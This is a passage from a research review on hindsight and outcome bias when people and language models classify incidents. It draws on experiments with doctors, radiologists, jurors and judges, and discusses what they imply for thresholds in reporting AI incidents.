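Adding reviewers does not reduce hindsight bias if they all know the outcome. If each of three reviewers has a 64% chance of voting to report, a majority will do so about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if none of them knew the outcome. Adding reviewers would also make the decisions look more consistent.

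### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey tested outcome bias using cases that stated the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart disease has a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. He recovers in some versions and dies in others. Participants rated the quality of the decision to operate, understanding that they had all the information the doctor had.

Participants in Baron and Hershey's study rated the same decision as better when the patient lived. They also thought the decision-maker more competent after a good result and were more willing to let that person decide for them. Yet most of those asked said that outcomes should not count in such a rating. Every version gave the same 8% risk, so differing views of the danger are unlikely to explain the ratings.

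Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of these experiments online with nearly 700 people and found a clearer effect than the original. The effect appeared even among participants who said the outcome should not matter. Each person saw only one ending, whereas Baron and Hershey had shown participants both. This may explain some of the increase, because people who see both endings can notice that they are being inconsistent.

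Outcome bias should have less influence on whether an event counts as reportable, since most thresholds depend on harm or danger and not on the quality of a decision. It becomes important once an authority considers a penalty. It could also affect classification if a threshold referred to "inadequate" safeguards, because a reviewer would then have to judge the company's choices.

### When nothing bad happens

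The same tendency can make a dangerous event look safe. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission who, under time pressure, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version the mission went well. In another the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In a third the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost.

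Participants judged a manager whose mission avoided failure by luck about as favourably as one whose mission had no problem, and more favourably than one who lost the spacecraft. The managers of the near miss and the failed mission had made identical decisions, and the same flaw had appeared in both missions. Participants gave little weight to the warning in the near miss, which was absent from the trouble-free mission.

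In a further experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover decided whether to keep driving when a storm threatened to damage it. Those told that earlier rovers had come through similar storms were more willing to drive on, even though everyone was given the same figure for the risk. A near miss may therefore change how dangerous a situation feels without changing anyone's estimate of the probability of harm.

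This is a problem for risk-based triggers, which depend on people recognising near misses. The hospital's staff might remember the caught dosing error as a time the pharmacist's check worked, although it worked only because the pharmacist had met the patient. Even if the rule covered near misses, they could decide in good faith that there was nothing to report.

The wording of an account seems to affect how people respond to a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more precautions when a near miss came across as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer when it came across as a disaster that did not happen. An incident form could therefore ask what stopped the harm and whether the same thing would stop it next time. But a vivid description of what almost happened could lead people to exaggerate the danger.

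### Remedies

Warnings are easy to give but do little to reduce hindsight bias. In the 1970s, Fischhoff told participants about the bias and urged them to avoid it, without much success. Pohl and Hell (1996) also found no reduction after explaining the effect in full and letting people practise.

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that participants showed less hindsight bias when they had to explain how the opposite result might have come about. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that asking for too many alternatives backfires. People who had to list ten ways things could have gone differently showed more bias than people who had to list two, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely. An incident form should therefore ask for one or two alternatives.

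The most direct remedy is for reviewers to write down their judgement before they learn the outcome, because they may misremember it afterwards. In 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

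Making an estimate before the outcome is known doesn't prevent hindsight bias in later estimates. Ninety students in Germany put the probability of a result at 50% on average before learning that it had occurred. Moments later, when they knew the result and had been told to disregard it, they put it at 63%. A company that estimates the danger more than once should therefore keep every estimate.

In the same experiment, students who learned the result first gave it an average probability of 59%. The experimenters then showed them the scenario again without the result and asked them to try not to use it, and their average dropped to 49%. They could evidently answer much as an uninformed person would. Two weeks later, people's answers stayed close to whichever one they had given last, so the order of the questions had a lasting effect. However, the students had heard about hindsight bias beforehand,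 and some may have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

### Language models as classifiers

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to classify reports in the AI Incident Database automatically. The model first summarises each incident, assigns it to categories of risk and cause, and lists the harms. In a separate step, it rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, such as physical injury and financial loss.

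These severity ratings measure reported harm, so the model needs information about the outcome, and using it is not a bias. It would become a problem if someone used the same tool to judge how dangerous an incident had been or whether the company should have foreseen it. The tool's second step receives only structured information about the harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports led to errors. A similar design could remove the outcome before the model estimates the danger.

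Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. MIT, which publishes the results as the AI Incident Tracker, states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Neither comparison checks for hindsight bias, because the model and the human raters all read reports that include the outcome.

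Language models can show hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. In another experiment that year, models answered questions about legal responsibility that researchers had earlier put to people, and the outcome shifted the models' answers much more than the people's. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because effect sizes are relative to how much answers vary, and the models' answers varied less.

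Newer models have produced a different pattern. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. The models rated how likely a consequence was, either without knowing what happened or after learning that it had occurred. In the second case, Jhang instructed them to ignore the outcome and judge from the situation alone.

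GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) all gave slightly lower probabilities when told the outcome than when not told it. This is the opposite of the error Fischhoff's students made. When Jhang dropped the instruction to ignore the outcome, ratings rose by 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 for one of the Gemini settings. The models may overcorrect when told to disregard the outcome, but Jhang does not identify a cause. The situations come from a public dataset, so they may have been in the models' training data. They are also mundane, and a death might affect a model's answers more than an ordinary event does.

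Outcomes can also influence a model through its own notes. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, created 256 invented tasks in which an AI agent could choose between two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other. In the key condition, the agent had chosen the more reliable tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson along with the full record of both tools.

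The second session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note instead. Much of this difference came from tasks whose records did not include the fact that failures were independent of each other, so a recent failure might reasonably suggest a fault. A smaller effect remained even when the records included this fact. The effect varied widely between models, and five of the eleven, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed little or no effect.

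Nakayashiki also tested two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, reduced it to 3.1%. This suggests that incident trackers should have models summarise harmful and harmless events under the same instructions, particularly if another step relies on the summary.

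No published experiment appears to have asked people or models to classify the same AI incident from reports with and without the outcome. Such a test would be fairly simple with people but harder with models. If newspapers covered an incident before a model's training ended, the model may know the outcome even when the researcher removes it from the report. Jhang cites work showing that models have only a limited ability to simulate not knowing later events. Researchers testing models would therefore need invented incidents, or real ones too recent or obscure for the model to have read about.

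## Studies of medical review

Hospitals often ask doctors to read the file of a patient who came to harm and grade what happened. Like people who classify AI incidents, these reviewers usually know how the case ended. They also work in the field they are judging, so their errors are probably a better guide to errors in professional classification than those of students who read about a war in Nepal.

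### Grading the same care with different endings

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the patient recovered or was left with permanent damage. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose.

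The anaesthetists could call the care appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. They had no checklist and relied on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. In 15 of the 21 pairs, they rated the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent.

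Every patient in these cases was hurt, so the experiment can't show how reviewers treat a near miss. It also had no group that rated the care without knowing the outcome, so the difference in ratings could mean that permanent injuries made reviewers harsher, that temporary ones made them more lenient, or both.

Gupta and colleagues (2011) included such a group in *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*. They asked 587 emergency physicians to rate the care in six scenarios, which ranged from poor to outstanding. Good outcomes raised the ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them, so the larger distortion was toward leniency. When the care was middling, the outcome shifted the rating by about one step, for instance from "good" to "average". The outcome mattered less when the care was plainly good or plainly bad. The researchers found no sign that a few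 individuals were responsible for the bias, so a hospital could not solve the problem by dropping its most biased reviewers.

*Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality* (Banham-Hall and Stevens, 2019) surveyed 93 clinicians in Britain, using three short case notes for an imaginary hospital meeting. In each case, the patient either recovered fully or died soon after going home. Clinicians rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died. For a patient with a headache, the rating fell from adequate to poor when the patient died. The study found no effect for a patient with chest pain. Senior clinicians were as susceptible to the bias as junior ones.

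The survey was small and may have come from a single hospital. Simon Carley, who reviewed it for the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, also points out that every case drew the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. British hospitals have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients or families when care has gone wrong. Banham-Hall and Stevens worried that a biased review could therefore lead a hospital to tell a family that an error caused a death when it did not.

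Knowing the outcome also affects how many faults reviewers find. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017), 37 physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis read eight diagnostic work-ups and chose from a list the cognitive biases they thought were present. They found an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one.

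The reviewers did not agree on which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A wrong diagnosis is some evidence of faulty reasoning, so a modest rise in the number of biases reported could be reasonable. But the reviewers had little basis for reporting twice as many when they couldn't agree on any particular bias.

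### Estimating the danger

In all of these studies, people judged whether somebody did a good job. A risk-based trigger requires a judgment of how dangerous an event was, and one medical experiment included a similar question. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, gave 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, four of the cases that Gupta and colleagues had used. The doctors saw each case with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending, in varying combinations. They rated the care and also estimated the probability of a bad outcome.

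Ratings of the care varied with the outcome much as they had in the American study. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of doctors who were not told the outcome considered the care adequate, compared with 88% of those told of a good outcome and 44% of those told of a bad one, a perforated appendix. In the chest pain case, where the care was poor, the figures were 8%, 24% and 5%, in the same order. Ratings that are already low have little room to fall, so whether knowing the outcome mostly raises or mostly lowers ratings depends partly on how doctors rate the care without it.

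The estimates of danger were as follows:

| Case | Told of a bad ending | Told no ending | Told of a good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Abdominal pain | 32.4% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Trauma | 43.5% | 32.1% | 31.5% |
| Chest pain | 62.2% | 49.2% | 38.2% |

Across the four cases, knowing about a bad ending raised the estimate by an average of 10.8 points compared with not knowing the ending. The average was the same in Fischhoff's first experiment, though here the judges were professionals assessing a familiar kind of patient. If a rule required a report whenever the chance of serious harm exceeded 25%, the average doctor would not report the abdominal pain case without knowing the ending, but would report it after hearing about the appendix.

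Some of the rise could be legitimate learning, since the published method does not mention any instruction to disregard the outcome. Under the tally from the hospital example, though, one bad outcome justifies moving from 14.9% to 32.4% only if the earlier estimate was based on the equivalent of about four patients. These doctors had nearly 14 years of experience on average and must have seen far more patients with abdominal pain. Hedden's argument still applies, but it would have to explain why the estimate doubled.

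Good outcomes had no consistent effect on the estimate, which was 11 points lower for chest pain, almost unchanged for trauma and headache, and higher for abdominal pain. This is weaker support than one might expect for the idea that reviewers of a near miss will underestimate its danger. Reviewers may judge the conduct more kindly without thinking the event was less dangerous, as Dillon and Tinsley's experiments with storms also suggested.

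The headache case showed no significant effect on either question. Plaum and colleagues suggest that doctors recognised the bad outcome as rare whichever ending they read. The excellent care in that case could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The change from 6.6% to 8.0% is only 1.4 percentage points, but it is about a fifth of the original estimate, which could matter under a threshold set at a low probability.

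### Seeing more on an old film

Radiology offers a different kind of evidence because radiologists can re-examine old images. Interval cancers are breast cancers that cause symptoms after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. When radiologists go back to the screening films, they sometimes find a sign of the tumour that nobody reported.

How often radiologists judge that a cancer was missed depends on what they know when they review the films. In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (Hofvind et al., 2005), six radiologists re-examined films from 231 interval cancers in Norway. Reading individually, they classified 46 cancers (19.9%) as missed when they were blinded and the cancers were mixed among normal films, and 83 (35.9%) when they knew about the cancers.

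The threshold mattered even more. When a cancer counted as missed if at least four radiologists scored the film 2 or higher on a five-point scale of suspicion, 39 cancers qualified. Raising the required score to 4 reduced that number to three.

Knowing what is on a film seems to change what a radiologist can make out, so informed reviewers who blame a colleague for ignoring a faint shadow may be seeing it more clearly than the colleague did. Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, showed 16 radiologists blurred chest X-rays that each contained one small growth. The radiologists first reduced the blur until they could detect the growth, then increased it until the growth disappeared. The two points differed significantly, and the effect was larger for growths that were harder to see.

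This result could partly reflect reluctance to change an answer, since the radiologists adjusted one image continuously. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, designed a test that makes this less likely. They asked 34 radiologists to say whether mammograms shown at five levels of visual noise contained a mass or a calcification (a deposit of calcium). In some blocks the radiologists saw clean versions first and noisier ones later, and in others the order was reversed. Six mammograms alternated unpredictably, so a radiologist could not simply repeat the previous answer.

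At the highest noise level, radiologists who had already seen the clean versions told the two abnormalities apart better than those who started with the noisy versions, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.55. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen calcification gets a more calcification-like rating than a randomly chosen mass, so guessing gives 0.5. This small difference is in accuracy, which would not improve if radiologists merely exaggerated how visible an abnormality was or felt harsher towards a colleague. Some radiologists may have recognised a repeated image by its outline, although the researchers grouped similar outlines to prevent this.

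An honest second look is therefore a poor test of what the first reader could have seen. Schill and colleagues cite an older study of cases that two or three physicians had judged normal. In 82% of them, later reviewers found a tumour "visible in retrospect", up to 53 months before the diagnosis. The tumours were presumably there, but we can't tell from this how many a careful reader would have found in an ordinary pile of films.

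However, informed reviewers' verdicts partly reflect evidence that people noticed at the time, as Hedden would expect. *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) compared such reviews with the suspicion scores that two radiologists had recorded at the original screening. Among interval cancers that informed reviewers later classified as missed, at least one of the original radiologists had noted some suspicion in 21% of cases, compared with 8% among those classified as truly negative. For cancers detected at the next round of screening, the figures were 31% and 10%. In most of the "missed" cases, though, neither radiologist had noted any suspicion.

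Blind readers sometimes find more errors than informed reviewers do. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, had five outside radiologists review films from a screening trial. The blind readers gave a score of at least 2 to 43% of the earlier films of women whose cancer appeared at the next screening, while the informed review classified only 19% as false negatives. But the blind readers also gave such scores to 48% of the films of women with negative results. Including these normal films showed that a low score from a blind reader was weak evidence of a missed cancer.

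The same problem affects evaluations of AI systems. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues, who tested one algorithm on chest X-rays against two sets of labels. The algorithm found 82.7% of abnormalities when the people labelling the X-rays had seen only X-rays, but 69.6% when they had also consulted CT scans, which show more detail. The more sensitive labels therefore raised the algorithm's apparent miss rate from 17% to 30%. Both rates are useful, since the higher one measures how many of the patient's abnormalities the algorithm misses, and the lower one measures how many it misses among those a human could see on the X-ray.

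English breast screening services apply a threshold that takes hindsight into account. Under the government guidance *Breast screening* (2024), at least two reviewers independently examine the old films before seeing those taken at diagnosis. They class a cancer that is obvious only with hindsight as "satisfactory with learning points". A case becomes a notifiable safety incident only if the appearance is obviously malignant and all the reviewers agree that they would have recalled the woman.

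This rule protects radiologists from being faulted for missing faint signs, but it leaves some real errors unreported. It hides the location of the cancer from reviewers, but they still know that every woman whose films they are re-reading developed one. According to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme*, a national survey found that screening units still classify these cancers in different ways.

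### How far reviewers agree on harm

A harm-based trigger doesn't depend on what anyone could have seen, but people still have to grade the harm. Hospitals use scales that run from no harm to death, and several studies have measured how consistently staff apply them. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (2020), Korean nurses using an American scale agreed with a kappa of 0.21 on the degree of harm and 0.28 on its duration. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and colleagues (2015) also found fairly poor agreement among nurses who graded invented errors. If a scale had two grades and nurses used each half the time, a kappa of 0.21 would mean that two nurses agreed on about 60% of events, compared with 50% by chance.

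Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting agreement for chance matters most when nearly all events fall into one class. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (2026), general practitioners reviewed prisoners' medical records for avoidable harm and agreed 92.9% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.12. Because avoidable harm was rare, reviewers who answered "no harm" almost every time would have agreed on about 92% of the records by chance. A company that reports 93% agreement among its incident classifiers might also have little agreement beyond chance.

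The practitioners also disagreed with the researchers who ran the study. The two groups agreed on 69% of a sample of 335 cases (kappa 0.37). The practitioners often said harm had occurred where the researchers saw poor care that had caused none. So trained people reading the same accounts could disagree about whether harm had occurred, which is what a harm-based trigger depends on.

Higher agreement is possible. In *Getting the whole story* (2021), two researchers who coded patients' complaints reached a kappa of 0.63 for the level of harm, though their version of kappa gave partial credit for near agreement. A review of definitions, *What is preventable harm in healthcare?* (2012), found values from 0.23 to 0.95 for whether harm was preventable. Small research teams that develop a coding scheme together probably agree more than staff across many hospitals, and companies reporting AI incidents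 will be more like the hospitals.

The Dutch experiment allows a comparison between this noise and hindsight bias. If each group had about 64 doctors, the confidence intervals imply that estimates by doctors who were not shown an ending had a standard deviation of roughly 16 points for abdominal pain, 26 for trauma and 30 for chest pain. A bad ending moved the averages by 17.5, 11.4 and 13 points respectively. In the trauma and chest pain cases, the standard deviation was more than twice the shift.

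The classification of a single incident may therefore depend more on who reviews it than on whether the reviewer knows the outcome. Knowing the outcome matters relatively more when an authority adds up a year of reports, because individual differences partly cancel out but a shift that affects most reviewers in the same direction does not.

### From medical care to AI incidents

The largest effects in this literature are on judgments of conduct, so they matter less for deciding whether an event is reportable than for deciding any later penalty. A company that applied the EU's definition of a serious incident to Caplan and colleagues' twin cases might correctly report only the one with the permanent injury.

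The rise in estimated danger applies more directly to incident classification, because a risk-based trigger requires the same kind of estimate. The radiology results are relevant to rules that depend on what somebody could have noticed, such as New York's standard of reasonable belief. They suggest that an official who knows about a theft may see signs of it more clearly in a server log, as well as judge the company more harshly.

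The comparison between films and logs is only an analogy, but there is some evidence that hindsight also affects how people read written records. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, held group discussions with ten doctors about a psychiatric patient and revealed the outcome halfway through. Doctors who learned that the patient had killed someone began to point to passages about risk to others that they had previously paid less attention to, but they did not change their preferred treatment plan. The results are preliminary and come from only ten participants, so they may suggest how the bias works but do not measure how large it is.

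The poor agreement on harm scales applies most directly to AI incidents, since interpreting phrases such as "serious harm to a person's health" requires the same judgement that nurses make. AI incidents may be harder to grade, because the person classifying them often works from a complaint or a news report, while a nurse has access to the patient.

The size of any bias in AI reporting is hard to predict from these experiments, for two reasons. First, the doctors had nothing to lose by calling an event dangerous, whereas a company's staff may have to justify a report to their employer, which would work against the effect of a bad ending. Second, the doctors were estimating fairly common outcomes. When the cases had no ending, the lowest average estimate was 6.6%, for the headache case. A developer deciding whether deception by its model "materially increased catastrophic risk" may be estimating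 probabilities far below 1%.

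## Studies of jurors and judges

A court deciding a negligence case has to judge whether the defendant should have taken a precaution, given the danger that was apparent before the accident. A company applying a risk-based trigger faces a similar question about whether an event was dangerous enough to report. American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) was smaller than the probability of the injury (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

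B < P × L

Jurors have to use the probability of harm that a careful person could have estimated beforehand. But they hear the case only because someone claims to have suffered harm, so they nearly always know the outcome.

### The drawbridge experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people apply this formula after an accident. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge that had no operator in winter. Ice or debris caught under the lowered bridge could dam the river and flood properties upstream. A winter operator would cost the city $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million in damage, so the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

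The foresight group heard the evidence in a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The hindsight group heard the same witnesses in a lawsuit, after the city had not hired one and a barge had lodged under the bridge during its first winter, causing a flood that damaged a bakery. The evidence was mixed. The river had risen dangerously in 5 of the past 60 years, but never to the height of the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years.

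In the foresight group, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator. In the hindsight group, 57.7% (15 of 26) held the city liable for not hiring one, although the judge in the recording had told them to use only the information available when the city decided.

A third group heard the same trial with a stronger instruction. The judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently, and the city's lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had occurred. These requests made almost no difference, and 56.0% (14 of 25) still held the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may not have actually imagined other outcomes. In the experiments where considering alternatives had worked, people had to state their reasons.

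The students' estimates of the probability changed less than their verdicts. Kamin and Rachlinski report the average estimates separately for students who decided for and against the city, and combining them gives about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. The share who decided against the city more than doubled because many estimates were close to the 10% threshold. The most common estimates were 5% and 15%, one on each side of the threshold, so the students may also have chosen a verdict first and then a number to fit it.

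By Hedden's argument, some of this rise could be reasonable. A juror who cannot tell whether the evidence supports 5% or 15% would start with an estimate of 10%, and learning of a flood in the first winter would justify raising it to 12.5%. So a juror could cross the threshold without bias if they had been undecided, but not if they had been confident in 5%.

The experiment was small, and allowing only for sampling error, the true gap between foresight and hindsight could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 points. The students also decided without the discussion a jury would have. Nobody told them that the bakery had the burden of proof, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that this omission may have enlarged the effect.

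### The therapist and the railroad

Under the California ruling *Tarasoff*, a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims. Labine and Labine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, asked 297 local residents to judge therapists who had treated potentially dangerous patients. The therapist did the same things in all three versions of the case, but the patient became violent in one version and did not in another, and the third left out the outcome.

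Residents who read that the patient became violent were more likely to call the therapist negligent. They also rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable. The therapist's choice resembles OpenAI's decision about whether to refer a user to the police, which the next section describes.

A later survey found a different pattern among professionals judging similar cases. In it, 235 American psychiatrists read about one suicidal patient and one potentially violent patient whom a colleague had released. Those who knew that the patient had gone on to commit suicide or kill someone rated the risk at release higher, but they were not significantly more likely to call the colleague's care substandard.

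Punitive damages require a harsher judgement than negligence does. Juries award them to punish a defendant, often for recklessness, meaning the defendant knew of a grave danger and disregarded it. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed people eligible for jury duty a video about a railroad that had been ordered to stop running trains on a hazardous stretch of track. A third decided whether the railroad should have to obey the order. The rest learned that trains had kept running and an accident had caused environmental damage, then decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages.

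In the foresight group, 33% decided against the railroad, compared with 67% in the hindsight group. The average estimate of the probability of an accident was 34% in foresight and 59% in hindsight, according to Matt Groebe's summary in The Jury Expert. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups answered different legal questions. However, punishing a company should require stronger justification than issuing a precautionary order, so this difference should have made the hindsight group more lenient.

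Some participants read that the accident had cost $240,000 and others that it had cost $24 million, but their answers did not differ on any measure. This suggests that learning that harm occurred matters more than learning how much. However, *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) reports that mock jurors have used the severity of an injury to decide whether the defendant was liable, although in law it should affect only the amount of damages.

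### Judges given similar cases

Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, gave the railroad case to 95 American state judges and found that the accident affected them less than it affected 277 mock jurors. In foresight, 15% of the judges ruled against the railroad, compared with 25% in hindsight. The difference was not statistically significant, but Hastie and Viscusi expected that it would be in a larger sample. If about half the judges were in each group, the true difference could be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 26.

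Their estimates of the danger changed more clearly. Judges who knew about the accident rated its probability almost twice as high as the foresight group did, as the mock jurors had. The judges' bias about the danger seems to have been much the same as the jurors', but to have affected their rulings less.

The costs in the case help explain this. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million and the accident caused $24 million in damage, so by Hand's formula the railroad was negligent if the probability of an accident was above 9.6%. But in hindsight, no judge who estimated the probability at below about 35% ruled against the railroad. The judges apparently required much more than negligence before they would punish it. A judge with that standard could raise an estimate from 15% to 30% and still give the same ruling.

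Exxon, which had an interest in limiting jury awards, paid for part of this research. The law professor Richard Lempert later criticised Hastie and Viscusi's work on judges and juries as a "failure of a social science case for change". They replied in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* (Viscusi and Hastie, 2002) that his account was confusing and incorrect.

*Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, tested judges' hindsight bias more directly. The judges read about a prisoner who had sued over negligent medical treatment. According to Guthrie's *Misjudging* (2007), the case materials said that a district court had dismissed the claim and found that the prisoner knew it had no legal basis. The researchers gave different groups of judges different accounts of how an appeals court had ruled, then asked which result had been most likely. The judges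 tended to choose the one they had just read about.

*Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011), a later study by the same researchers, tested whether knowing what a search found affects judges' rulings on probable cause. American police generally need probable cause for a search, meaning a reasonable belief that it will reveal contraband or evidence of a crime. A judge considering a warrant decides this before the search, while a judge deciding whether to admit evidence from a warrantless search already knows what the police found. In three experiments, the researchers gave 900 state and federal judges hypothetical cases of both kinds. Surprisingly, judges ruled similarly on probable cause whether or not they knew the outcome, although knowing it distorted their estimates of how likely the search had been to succeed.

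The 2001 and 2011 results conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, the outcome affected judges' estimates of how likely a result had been. Only the 2011 experiment also asked judges for a ruling on their own authority, and those rulings did not shift with the outcome.

People without judicial experience have been less consistent in search cases. Kamin and Rachlinski cite a 1989 experiment in which students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit against police over an allegedly illegal search. They sympathised more with the person suing when the police had found nothing, although what police find does not affect whether a search was legal. Marshall, Brank and Groscup (2024), in *Search and Reflect*, also found that participants were more likely to see probable cause for searching a vehicle when they knew the outcome.

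*Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which knowing the outcome of a criminal case biased professional judges' findings of negligence. It describes the earlier evidence on judges as "sparse and inconsistent", which is fair, since the railroad and search cases only partly support the idea that judges resist the bias.

Real trials are harder to interpret because they have no foresight group. In March 2009, six Italian scientists and a former official met to assess the risk of a major earthquake near L'Aquila, and six days later an earthquake killed about 300 people there. In 2012, a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the court overestimated what the seven should have known. But an appeals court, which also knew about the earthquake, acquitted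 the six scientists in 2014.

### Why rulings on searches held steady

A likely explanation is precedent. American courts have decided many cases about searches, often on narrow facts such as an informant's tip or the smell of drugs in a car. A judge who compares a new case with these decisions can rule without estimating the chance that the search would succeed, so an inflated estimate is unlikely to affect the ruling. In a negligence case, the judge has to decide what was foreseeable and reasonable, and hindsight can more easily affect that decision.

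Other experiments give this explanation some support. Guthrie describes a contract dispute in which a consultant claimed a film studio had promised him a producer credit. In the control group, 55.6% of judges ruled for the consultant. Other judges first heard a recording in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Most of them ruled the recording inadmissible because it was a confidential conversation with a lawyer, but only 29.2% of those judges then ruled for the consultant. These judges had trouble ignoring evidence they had excluded. In criminal cases, though, judges managed to disregard illegally seized evidence and an inadmissible confession, both of which are governed by detailed and familiar law.

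However, the psychiatrists who reviewed their colleagues' decisions showed a similar pattern without any comparable precedent. They gave higher estimates of the risk but did not find significantly more negligence. Their survey may have been too small to detect a change in the verdicts, since psychiatrists without forensic training showed a tendency to find more negligence. Still, the survey suggests that this pattern may not require detailed precedent.

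A simpler possibility is that many of the cases were not close to the threshold. Suppose a judge thinks a 40% chance of finding drugs is enough for probable cause. If knowing the outcome raises the judge's estimate from 50% to 65%, the ruling stays the same. In the drawbridge case, many people were near the threshold, and a small change in the average estimate accompanied a large change in verdicts. Researchers could test this by giving judges search cases of varying strength and checking whether hindsight affects rulings in the closest ones.

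Practice may also help judges avoid hindsight bias. In an ordinary hearing about whether to exclude evidence, the police have nearly always found something, so judges have many chances to learn that a successful search may still have been illegal. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, are cautious about how far judges' skill extends. In one experiment they review, the statistics implied only about an 8% chance that negligence had caused an accident, but more than 40% of judges put the chance above 75%. However, they also think that research on judges probably concentrates too much on their failings.

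Whichever explanation is right, the people who classify AI incidents have fewer advantages. No cases have been decided on when deception by a model "materially increased catastrophic risk", and few people have experience applying the phrase. Regulators could publish examples as they accumulate. But if officials knew the outcomes when they decided the first cases, anyone who later followed those decisions could repeat any bias in them.

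### Keeping the outcome from the decision-maker

A judge deciding whether to issue a warrant avoids hindsight bias because the outcome has not happened yet. Courts hearing a case afterwards can only limit what the judge or jury learns. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer shot a man who, by the officer's account, appeared to be reaching for a weapon. A federal appeals court held that the jury should not have heard that the man was unarmed, because the officer did not know this when he fired.

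Excluding such a fact may deprive a jury of evidence about whether the man made the movement the officer described. *Hindsight Evidence* therefore proposes that judges weigh how much an outcome reveals about the decision against the risk of prejudice. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 already requires a similar comparison for other evidence.

Courts can also split a trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant is liable before they hear how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Groebe describes a test of this method based on the drawbridge case. College students judged the precaution in foresight, in an ordinary trial or in a split trial, where they knew there had been a flood but not how severe it was. The table compares his results with those for Kamin and Rachlinski's instruction.

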